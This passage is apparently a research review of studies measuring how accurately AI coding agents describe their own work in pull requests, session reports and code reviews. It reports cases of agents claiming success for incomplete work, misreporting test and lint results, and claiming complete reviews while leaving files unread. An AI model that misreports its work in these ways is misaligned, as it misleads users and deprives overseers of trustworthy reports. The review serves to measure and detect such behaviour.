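The benchmark is harder than most real projects in one respect, because it hides the tests for earlier requests. A real repository would normally contain those tests, and the agent could have run them. Some of the failures may also be caused by problems with the benchmark. A language model flagged this as a possibility in a third of all failures. A second model reran those cases, along with some unlabelled ones, and confirmed a problem with the tests in 795 cases, or 17% of all failures. The requests also cover new behaviour generally, so the 59% doesn't apply directly to pull requests that fix bugs.

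Cuadron and Gupta also looked at what the agents wrote in a smaller sample of earlier runs by five models. In 61.3% of 300 failed submissions, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. The same was true of 49.7% of 300 successful submissions, so a claim of success after a passing test run did not indicate that the work was correct. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent had a warning, because its own test output last showed a test failing that later failed in the hidden check too.

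Another agent's opinion was weak evidence that code was correct. When the ten models judged whether finished implementations were correct, they were right 53% of the time.

### What authors offer as evidence of speed

Claims about speed should be easier to support, because an author can time the program before and after the change. Peng and colleagues have twice studied how often authors report such evidence.

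*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study from December 2025, used 324 agent and 83 human pull requests from AIDev. After the researchers removed changes with no meaningful effect on performance, 45.7% of the agent pull requests and 63.6% of the human ones reported some kind of validation. Among those that did, 25% of the agent pull requests and 49% of the human ones relied mainly on benchmarks, which measure the program's performance. But the human sample was small and came from more popular repositories.

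The larger study corrects both problems. It covers 1,130 agent and 1,130 human pull requests from December 2024 to June 2026, from the same set of repositories and matched by week. Three language models read each pull request's description, comments, commit messages and code, and a majority vote determined whether the pull request reported validation and what kind.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
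| Reported any validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Main evidence was reasoning about the code* | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Main evidence was a benchmark* | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| The same, April to June 2025 | 31.6% | 49.4% |
| The same, April to June 2026 | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| Gave at least one performance figure* | 50.9% | 52.4% |

*Among pull requests that reported validation.

So agents and people reported validation about equally often, and agents had caught up in their use of benchmarks by the end of the period. The early gap in the pilot may therefore be out of date. But the two studies' overall rates aren't directly comparable. Even in the first half of the larger study's period, 69.5% of agents' pull requests reported validation, well above the pilot's 45.7%. The studies used different samples, and in the pilot, people settled the cases on which the models disagreed.

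The rate of about 80% counts arguments with no measurement behind them as "validation", so it is less reassuring than it sounds. An agent might explain that a new way of joining pieces of text takes time proportional to the number of pieces, while the old way took time proportional to the square of that number. The explanation can be correct even if users notice no difference because the program only ever joins ten pieces. Of all the pull requests, including those without validation, only about 37% of the agents' and 46% of the human ones had a benchmark as their main evidence.

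About half of the pull requests with validation gave no performance figure. The researchers searched the text for figures, so they would have missed any that appeared only in a screenshot or on a linked page. The search also produced false alarms, about one in eight in a sample.

Authors also seldom mentioned the drawbacks of an improvement. Caching, for example, saves time by keeping results in memory. Of 96 pull requests that reported a gain from caching or a similar technique, only 17 also reported that memory use got worse. Agents and people were almost equally likely to mention this. If the others used more memory too, their descriptions were true but omitted something a reviewer would want to know.

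Neither study shows whether the reported evidence was true. Peng and colleagues did not run the code or repeat any measurements, and they warn that agents may have learned to imitate how people report benchmarks. In the pilot, they found a description that claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up with no benchmark code to support it. The growth in benchmark reporting could reflect better testing, more convincing descriptions, or both.

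### What happened when researchers ran the code

The next step is to run the old and new versions and compare them. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) noted that evidence of this kind was limited. Qi and colleagues have since identified 1,262 performance changes by six agents in AIDev's later release, which includes pull requests up to October 2025, and rerun a small selection of them.

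They first drew 30 rejected changes whose authors had reported a measurement, and managed to run 23. For each change, a Claude agent ran the same task three times on the old version and three times on the new one. The researchers then divided the old cost, such as running time, by the new cost to get the measured speed-up *r*<sub>m</sub>. If *r*<sub>c</sub> is the speed-up that the author claimed, the claim held if

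*r*<sub>m</sub> − 1 ≥ ½(*r*<sub>c</sub> − 1)

A change that claimed to make the code twice as fast therefore had to make it at least 1.5 times as fast. Even by this generous rule, only 6 of the 23 claims held, while 4 held partly and 13 did not hold at all. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share that held runs from about 13% to 46%. In 16 cases, the Claude agent had to invent the task, and the invented task may not have included the conditions under which the change helps.

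Of the 13 failures, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change that its description reported. One of the five that made no measurable difference also lacked the change it described, and its build output was byte-for-byte identical to the old version's. So at least two of the 23 descriptions reported a change that had not been made, which a careful reading of the diff could have revealed. Another author took both the "before" and "after" measurements from the same branch, and so compared a version of the code with itself.

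A change that really speeds up code can also make it behave incorrectly. One change to browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate web pages, made the code 1.19 times as fast. But on a test page with 2,000 interactive elements, the new version found only 1,334 of them.

For merged changes, the researchers used more runs and a stricter rule. The new version had to be at least 5% faster by a statistically clear margin, and the measurement had to be compatible with any figure the author had claimed. Of 30 merged changes, 18 met this standard, 3 improved the code by less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made it slower. In 14 of the 30, the new version behaved differently on inputs that the tests did not cover, though some differences may be harmless. All 30 came with test changes and were fairly easy to run in isolation, so they don't represent merged changes in general.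 Because the researchers judged merged and rejected changes by different rules, the results also don't show that claims about merged changes are more reliable.

The tests that agents add seldom help much in checking a claim about speed. Only 11% of the performance changes in the full collection came with a performance test or benchmark, and even these can be too lenient to show whether the code got faster. In rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, an agent added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code completed in about 41 microseconds. The test passed on both versions and would have failed only if the new code had been more than 2,000 times slower than the old code.

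## Are agents' descriptions less accurate than people's?

Nobody has yet shown whether agents' descriptions are less accurate than people's. Two studies from early 2026 compared them using AIDev. Agents scored slightly lower than people in one and slightly higher in the other, so the results seem to conflict. But both studies measured text similarity, and a false description can be very similar to the code.

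### Two comparisons

Both studies used agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and AIDev's human pull requests from January to June 2025. The human pull requests come from more popular repositories than the agent ones.

For *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Dung Pham and Taher Ghaleb took the pull requests whose text a language-identification model recognised as English, and randomly sampled 647 of the 22,633 by agents and 571 of the 4,009 by people. They compared each description with the commit messages in the same pull request. They also compared commit messages with code indirectly, by having a model called CodeT5 write a commit message for each diff and measuring how closely the real message resembled it.

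*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, by Daniel Ogenrwot and John Businge, compares each pull request's description with the lines that the pull request added or deleted. It includes only merged pull requests with usable diffs, 24,014 by agents and 5,081 by people.

| Texts compared | Measure | Agents | People | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and commit messages | GistEmbed, median | 0.86 | 0.88 | ε² = 0.04 |
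| Commit message and CodeT5's version | GistEmbed, median | 0.72 | 0.68 | ε² = 0.12 |
| Description and diff | CodeBERT, mean | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.2 standard deviations |
| Description and diff | GraphCodeBERT, mean | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Description and diff | Shared words (TF-IDF), mean | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.2 standard deviations |

An ε² of 0.04 means that the group a text belongs to explains about 4% of the variation in the scores' ranks. Pham and Ghaleb seem to have included a third group in this test, a set of high-quality examples from earlier research, so the effect size for agents versus people alone may differ.

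Ogenrwot and Businge did not publish effect sizes for similarity, but the gaps in standard deviations can be calculated from their means and spreads. Agents' lead on CodeBERT is small and doesn't hold across the whole range. The top quarter of human descriptions scored above 0.962, compared with 0.961 for agents.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

The results can all be true because the studies compared different pairs of texts. Suppose a developer writes "Fix parser" as both the commit message and the description. The two are identical, but neither is very similar to the code. An agent might use the same commit message but write a description of three detailed paragraphs. That description would be less similar to the commit message than the developer's description was, but more similar to the code.

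The choice of pull requests may also matter, though probably less. Ogenrwot and Businge kept only merged pull requests, which left out many of the worst agent descriptions. Developers had merged only 115 of the 406 pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged. But the other 291 were just over 1% of the pull requests in that study, too few to change an average much.

Pham and Ghaleb's language filter is harder to assess. They report that about 98% of the text was in English, yet only 67% of the agent pull requests and 61% of the human ones remained after filtering. If the filter caused the whole drop, most of what it removed was in English. The model may have assigned low confidence to descriptions that were very short or full of code. That would have removed some of the least informative descriptions, and more of them from the human pull requests.

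### What a similarity score measures

GistEmbed, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are embedding models. To compare two texts, researchers treat each text's list of numbers (768 of them in CodeBERT's case) as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

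The numbers in a real embedding have no simple meaning, but an imaginary model might produce only three, which measure how much a text concerns parsing, testing and documentation. The invented pull request from the first section makes the parser skip empty rows, adds two tests, adds a line to the changelog and raises the upload limit. If the model gives the pull request's diff the numbers (8, 4, 1), four possible descriptions might score as follows.

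| Description | Numbers | Cosine with the diff |
|---|---|---|
| The parser now skips empty rows. | (3, 0, 0) | 0.889 |
| The same, plus "Added unit tests for the parser." | (4, 2, 0) | 0.994 |
| The same again, plus "All tests pass." | (4, 3, 0) | 0.978 |
| The same again, plus "Updated the README." | (4, 3, 1) | 0.981 |

Adding "All tests pass" to a description changes the score by less than 0.02. The change is the same whether the tests passed or failed, because the diff doesn't record the test results.

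The false claim about the README raises the score slightly because the changelog line also counts as documentation. The shortest description is entirely true but gets the lowest score. None of the four descriptions mentions the higher upload limit, and these numbers don't reflect that change. One changed line in a long diff would probably have little influence on a real embedding too.

Ogenrwot and Businge also removed file headers from the diffs before comparing them. Their scores therefore don't account for the names of changed files, which are the most obvious evidence for a claim such as "Updated the README".

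### Why CodeBERT scores are almost always high

Among the 24,014 agent pull requests, the lowest CodeBERT score was 0.72, and half of the scores were between 0.914 and 0.961. Ogenrwot and Businge interpret the high scores as a sign that both agents' and people's descriptions capture the meaning of the code, but unrelated texts might score nearly as high.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured the similarity of 10,000 randomly paired pieces of code. In StarEncoder, a model of the same general type as CodeBERT, the average similarity was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the layer. They did not test CodeBERT, and they paired code with code rather than with descriptions.

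An earlier paper, *Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024), tested how well CodeBERT matches English comments from programs to the right code. It ranked the code snippets in a test set by their similarity to each comment. Each comment's score was one divided by the correct snippet's rank, so an average of 1 would mean the correct snippet always came first. Across seven programming languages, CodeBERT averaged between 0.000 and 0.011, so it hardly ever put the correct snippet near the top. Extra training for the task raised the average to between 0.25 and 0.62 in the six languages with training data. Ogenrwot and Businge do not mention any such training, and if they used the basic model, a lead of 0.007 means very little.

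A simple test of the scores would be to pair each description with the diff of a different pull request and calculate the similarity again. If the average stayed near 0.93, the original scores would show almost nothing about whether descriptions match their code. Neither study reports this test. Pham and Ghaleb used high-quality examples for comparison, which show what a good score looks like but not how high mismatched descriptions would score.

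Scores from different models aren't comparable either. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) cites a review that warns against assuming a cut-off learned for one model will work for another. So although descriptions scored 0.94 against diffs with CodeBERT and 0.86 against commit messages with GistEmbed, they don't necessarily match the diffs better.

The word-overlap measure doesn't have this crowding problem, and agents scored higher on it too. They probably use more of the code's own words, such as function names. That may make the descriptions more specific, but not necessarily accurate.

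### Can similarity detect false text?

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, had three fairly small language models each write commit messages for 268 code changes. Annotators judged 14% to 22% of the messages to be hallucinated, depending on the model, mostly because they conflicted with the code. The researchers then used CodeBERT to measure how similar each message was to its code change.

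CodeBERT similarity had a ROC-AUC of 0.59. ROC-AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated message scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

That result is weak, and it also seems to go in the wrong direction. A useful similarity measure should give hallucinated messages lower scores, which would put the statistic below 0.5. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the developer's own message, got 0.35, so the researchers don't appear to have reversed any of the scales. If they didn't, hallucinated messages were slightly more similar to the code than sound ones. When the researchers combined several measures to predict hallucination, higher CodeBERT similarity also counted as a sign of it.

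One possible reason is that a message can be vague but true, or false despite being full of names copied from the code. Small models wrote these messages, not coding agents, so the exact figure may not apply to pull requests. But Gong and colleagues tried an embedding method on agents' descriptions, and its poor precision suggests a similar problem.

### What agreement with commit messages shows

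A pull request's description and commit messages often have the same author, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is true. If an agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed a bug, it may say so in both places, which makes the texts more similar.

The evidence for agents' lead on commit messages has a different weakness, which is that it depends on CodeT5 describing each change correctly. Liu and colleagues found that 19.5% of the commit messages generated by CCT5, a model from the same T5 family, were hallucinated. If CodeT5 makes similar mistakes, an accurate commit message can get a low score because it disagrees with CodeT5's false description.

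Pham and Ghaleb also had the language model GPT-4o rate commit messages against established criteria for good ones. Agents' messages got a median of 4 out of 10 and people's got 2, the largest difference in the study (effect size ε² = 0.17). They acknowledge that a language model may favour text written by other models, and that neither the ratings nor the similarity scores fully measure factual correctness.

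Agents' messages may simply contain more detail. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects 1.3 million code edits that people made with agents, and describes the messages as much more detailed about intent and reasons than the terse ones in earlier collections.

### Do agents just combine their commit messages?

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual commits well but struggle to combine them into an account of the whole pull request. They suggest that agents rely on their commit messages instead of reasoning over the full change. Agents may well do this, but the evidence for it is weak.

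A description assembled from commit messages should closely resemble them, but the main result was that agents' descriptions resembled their commit messages slightly less than people's did.

Many agent pull requests also have only one commit, so there is nothing to combine. The median in the study was one commit for agents and two for people. A fairer test would use only pull requests with several commits.

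The other evidence comes from a model that predicts which agent descriptions are "good". Pham and Ghaleb counted a description as good if its similarity to the commit messages was at least 0.9. The model's inputs included the length of the title, the number of changed files and the average length of the commit messages. Commit message length was the most useful input, and messages of 13 words or more tended to go with good descriptions.

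The link between longer commit messages and "good" descriptions is close to circular, because the definition of "good" depends on the commit messages, and a longer message has more content for a description to match. The link would be likely even if every agent wrote its description from the full diff alone.

The model also misses most of the good descriptions, with a recall of 31.9%. The published figures imply that only about 17% of the descriptions were good, so calling every description "not good" would have been right about 83% of the time, only slightly less often than the model's 86.2%.

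Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that the model's low recall limits what it can explain. They found that the important factors stayed the same when they lowered the cut-off as far as 0.85. The link with commit message length may therefore be real, but it doesn't show how agents write descriptions. They also didn't build a similar model for people, who may rely on commit messages just as much.

A better test would look for significant changes that are in the diff but missing from every commit message. If agents regularly left those changes out of the description, and did so more often than people, that would support the theory.

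### The missing human baseline

No study appears to have checked the individual claims in both agents' and people's descriptions against the code. Gong and colleagues studied only agents, so there is no human rate to compare with their 1.7%. Watanabe and colleagues compared the style of five agents' descriptions with one another, but not with people's. Liu and colleagues judged models' commit messages against human ones, so they did not measure how often the human ones were wrong.

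People can also write inaccurate descriptions. They forget to update them after a review, or mention a change that they later removed. Agents would compare fairly well if 3% of human descriptions scored as badly as the ones Gong and colleagues flagged, but badly if only 0.3% did. Nothing published so far rules out either figure.

### A study that could settle it

Dautovi and Wu's method is a good starting point for choosing the pull requests. They paired agents' pull requests with people's from the same repositories. To keep agents' work out of the human group, they excluded pull requests that were listed in AIDev or came from bots or from anyone who had used an agent in that repository.

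Strict matching excluded 2,194 of the 3,760 sampled agent pull requests because they had no suitable human counterpart. Projects with a single maintainer who uses agents are especially likely to be excluded. The matches that were found were approximate, with 56% of the pairs in the same size range.

The next step would be to split each description into separate claims. Yang and colleagues point to earlier methods for this kind of checking, such as FActScore, which compares small claims with a chosen source of knowledge. In the new study, annotators would see one claim and the diff as it stood when review was requested, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to decide. They could use CI logs to settle some claims about tests.

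Showing annotators one claim at a time would also help hide who wrote it. Dautovi and Wu did not tell their annotators which pull requests came from agents, but they acknowledge that the account name or the description could reveal this. Rewriting the claims in a neutral style would remove most of those clues.

Omissions need a separate check. Someone who has not seen the description should list the significant changes in the diff, because the description may influence which changes seem important. A second person can then check which of those changes the description mentions.

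The labels will be difficult to get right. In Liu and colleagues' second pilot round, two annotators judging commit messages reached a kappa of only 0.38 before they discussed their disagreements. For example, the researchers count the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3" as a hallucination, but the code does add a separate path for version 3 and later, and the developer's own message describes the change as support for version 3. Calling it a "fix" may be wrong, but much of the rest seems right.

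The results should include the share of claims that are false and the share of descriptions with at least one false claim. Reporting Copilot and Devin separately would also help, because it is clearer that those agents wrote their descriptions themselves.

The study could be a manageable size. If 10% of human descriptions and 15% of agents' contained a false claim, about 690 pull requests from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation that treats pull requests as independent. At five claims per description, researchers would have to check roughly 6,900 claims across both groups. Detecting a difference between 1.7% and 3.4% would take about 1,350 pull requests from each group, slightly fewer than the 1,454 pairs that Dautovi and Wu already matched. The study would need more if many of the pull requests came from the same few projects.

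## What do agents' session records show that the diff cannot?

Session records can show whether many claims about testing and delivery are true when the diff cannot. Yang and colleagues used them to find that 37% of work reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, but that rate doesn't apply to pull-request descriptions.

### What a session record holds

The records come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. The developers install a tool called Entire.io and let it save their sessions on a separate branch of their repository. Each record holds the user's prompts, the agent's replies, and the agent's tool calls (commands, searches and file edits) with their results. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with over 2 million tool calls.

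Very little of what session records contain reaches the diff. More than 45% of the tool calls were terminal commands, and only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit. If a test failed and the agent tried three repairs and kept the last one, the diff contains only that repair.

The collection does not represent agent use in general, because about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code and the developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions. Abandoned work may leave no log, so the worst sessions are probably underrepresented.

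### Claims that agents took back

The first of two separate studies by Yang and colleagues looked at what kinds of false claims agents make. It builds on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to annotate 16,118 episodes, from 20,574 sessions, in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 such annotations and kept the cases in which the agent then admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims.

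| What was wrong | Claims | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Calling work complete when a required part was missing (110) |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | Misstating the result of a check (21) |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting a guess about a cause as established (25) |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | Crediting work to the wrong page, service or other object (13) |

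A few claims belong to two categories, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Agents that overstated their success had usually done some real work. In one session, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the web page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. A reviewer with only the diff would have seen the higher limit and might well have accepted the claim, because the agent hadn't changed the page's request, so it didn't appear in the diff.

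In another, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

The 21 misreported check results are the closest match to a false claim that "all tests pass". One agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for errors and formatting problems in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left a line showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." Biome can print the same line when it finds errors, and a later run found a formatting error.

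Such cases made up 6% of the claims, but that share is hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues included a claim only if a user challenged it and the agent gave way. Users will complain if they restart a server and get the same error, but they may not find out, at least during the session, that the agent never ran the tests it reported.

Resolving a challenged claim also took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent response and execution time (median 5.6 minutes). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably with the broken software rather than the false report.

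### Two pull requests that lacked the work

Two of the cases involve existing pull requests. In the first, a contributor's pull request from a fork conflicted with the main project, and the user wanted the agent to resolve the conflicts. The agent merged the changes, pushed a branch after 225 tests passed, and reported "Done."

The user asked why the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked which branch the pull request tracked and pushed again under the expected name, but nothing changed. The agent eventually found that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork. It connected to the fork, pushed the merge there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

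The pull request's page was enough to show that "Done" was false. Only the session record shows that the tests had passed and that the agent had completed the merge but pushed it to the wrong place. The repair therefore requires another push rather than redoing the work.

In the second case, an agent fixed a problem in a project's release process, pushed the fix to a branch and told the user that it was "already on that PR". But the pull request from that branch had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. New commits on a branch don't enter a pull request that has already merged, so the main version of the project didn't have the fix. A user who believed the agent might have started a release without it.

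Anyone could have caught this error by comparing two timestamps on GitHub. The session record matters here because it preserves the claim, which the agent made in conversation. A researcher who collected only pull requests would never have known about it.

### The rule behind the 37%

For their second study, Yang and colleagues sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions at random instead of relying on complaints. They took one work report from each session that had one, for a total of 435. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels.

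A claim counted as faithful if the records fully supported it, including its scope and any conditions it mentioned. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. If the evidence was missing, the claim stayed unresolved. A claim was not unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it, so an agent could say it had added a button without having clicked on it.

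Two of the reports show the difference between an unfaithful claim and an acceptable one. In the unfaithful one, the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button. In the other, the agent said that installing a project's packages had created a lockfile. The agent never checked whether the file was there, but the researchers accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates one.

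The rule is sensible, but the 37% needs careful reading:

- It combines false claims with claims that merely lacked support, and Yang and colleagues do not give separate totals for the two.
- It takes no account of importance. One agent in the first study created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10. A report with that slip and five correct claims would count just as much as one that announced a deployment that never happened.
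- A report whose only doubtful claim stayed unresolved counts as having no error, which pushes the figure down.

The 95% interval, accounting only for sampling error, is about 33% to 42%. Yang and colleagues say the percentage describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because reports from sessions with many reports were less likely to be selected.

Counting only developers' complaints would have given a much lower rate of unfaithful reports. Tang and colleagues started from 1,221 annotations of developers objecting to a false report. If all of these came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions they studied, developers objected about 21 times per 100 sessions. But in a sample of one report per session, 37 of every 100 reports had an unfaithful claim. Some of those claims were harmless or true, so developers had no reason to object, and others probably went unnoticed.

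### Why 37% and 1.7% don't conflict

Gong and colleagues' estimate from diffs was 1.7%, the share of agent pull requests that their similarity formula flagged. The two studies differ in almost every way.

| | 1.7% | 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Title and body of a pull request | An agent's account to its user |
| Evidence | The diff and a task label | The conversation and tool records before the report |
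| Error | A poor overall match | At least one false or unsupported claim |
| Unit | A closed pull request | One report per sampled session |
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | Sessions collected from January 2026 on |
| Agents | 72% Codex, 0.9% Claude Code | Mostly Claude Code |

Much of the gap probably comes from how an error is defined. The rule for work reports counts a report as an error if even one sentence is false, such as the README claim in the first section's example. The formula probably wouldn't count that description as an error.

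The two figures count different kinds of error, so one can't be converted into the other. Their ratio doesn't show that the formula misses 21 of every 22 bad descriptions, or that agents have become 22 times less accurate since 2025. The errors in the smaller figure aren't a subset of those in the larger one, because the formula can also flag descriptions that make no unfaithful claim, such as placeholder text or an accurate description that is very short and fits its task label badly.

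The agent's last work report and the pull request description may also differ in accuracy. SWE-chat could help measure the difference because it links sessions to commits in public repositories. A researcher could look up the pull requests that contain those commits and apply the same rule to both texts.

### Claims about what an agent read

A description may also say that the agent checked every place where the program uses a function. Reading a file doesn't change the diff, so reviewers can't verify that claim from the pull request. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested such claims with a benchmark called OverclaimBench.

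They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task's files fit within every model's context window, and they asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

The researchers then searched the tool results for the contents of each file. They counted a file as read if the results included even one line found nowhere else. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

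| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
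| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The other four models, whose weights are public, ranged from 65.0% to 85.1%.

The agents' ranking depends heavily on whether failing to mention skipped files counts as an error. Grok-4.6 seldom falsely claimed that its work was complete, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 always said whether its work was complete, but it was wrong more often than not. A reader who checks only written claims would rank Grok first of the eight agents by a wide margin.

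Runs that left files unread missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects and runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, compared with 32.4% for runs that had read something from every file. Users of the runs that admitted a gap at least knew that the review was partial.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents that had to delegate work to subagents (other agents that the main one starts) read every file more often, but their reports were no more honest. When some files still went unread, the reports were misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One plausible reason is that the main agent sees only the subagents' summaries. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

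These rates are too high to expect in everyday coding. The researchers used only five tasks and made them demanding on purpose, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A language model also judged whether each response disclosed the gap. But the main measurement is solid, because it checks whether a line from the file appeared in the tool results, which doesn't require judging whether the agent's conclusions were right.

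### Lower rates in other tests

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers, and compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted 9 of 61 reports (15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 26%), including 6 of the 42 on agents built from scratch and 3 of the 19 on improved agents. In all nine, the builder claimed to have completed the task. No report in which the builder admitted a partial failure turned out to be false, so such an admission may be a reason to trust the rest of a report, though the numbers are small.

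Part of the difference from 37% may come from the stricter standard of proof, which counted a report only if the records contradicted it. The tasks were also very different, so the remaining 22 percentage points aren't an estimate of how many claims merely lacked support.

Wang and colleagues also report on a third group of tasks, in which the builders added features to existing agent products, and 33 of those runs delivered something. In 13 of them, the delivered agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One agent, which was supposed to document the effects of code changes, declared its run complete after leaving four of the five required kinds of output empty. A pull request that said "adds a documentation agent" would describe the code accurately without revealing that the new agent would mislead its users.

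Parikh (2026) reports the mildest results in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and agent software a small repository and a one-line instruction, with a tempting shortcut that would make the work look finished. Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

Parikh also compared final messages with command logs and counted runs in which the agent said the tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the other agents never did. This is the closest to a direct count of invented test results, but it combines them with the two other faults. The tasks were also tiny, and an agent that has to read only three files has little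 reason to skip one.

### Do newer models report more accurately?

On some tests, models write dishonest summaries of their own coding sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on testing and safety published in June, includes a test called "Code summary honesty". According to a commentary by Digital Applied (2026), the models had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

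Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. It also reports that the model regressed by more often following instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

Anthropic tested its own models here. A low rate on one test doesn't carry over to another, since Claude Fable 5, which had the 4.6% rate, gave a misleading account of 75.5% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The likeliest explanation is that the tasks differ. When a session has failing tests, the failures are in the text and the model only has to repeat them, whereas to report an unread file it has to keep track of something it didn't do. The June card also has examples from Anthropic's own use of the model, including one where Claude said it had tested its work end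 to end when it hadn't.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. They say OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The problem remained, but without o3's score on the same tasks, this result doesn't show that the training failed.

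Smyth and colleagues also found that, within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead after an incomplete review. But they compared models of roughly the same generation, so the result is only weak evidence about progress over time.

The only long series comes from Tang and colleagues, who tracked developers' objections from February 2025 to April 2026. Objections per user message fell over that period, while a growing share of them concerned misreported work. The rate of objections about misreported work may still have fallen. For example, if total objections per message halved and the share about misreported work rose from 20% to 25%, that rate would have dropped by more than a third.

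The rise in the share of misreported work was no longer statistically significant in either group when the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents in the terminal. Terminal sessions became more common over the period, and they have a higher share of misreported work (27% against 20%) and fewer objections per message, so this shift could explain some of both trends.

### FaithDetector

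Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, an automated checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a complete work report and the session record up to that point, but nothing later, so a user's subsequent complaint can't influence its labels. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each one with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with a reason and the relevant evidence. The categories from the first study guide what it looks for.

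The researchers compared it with a simpler method, in which they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims, about 484 of them unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
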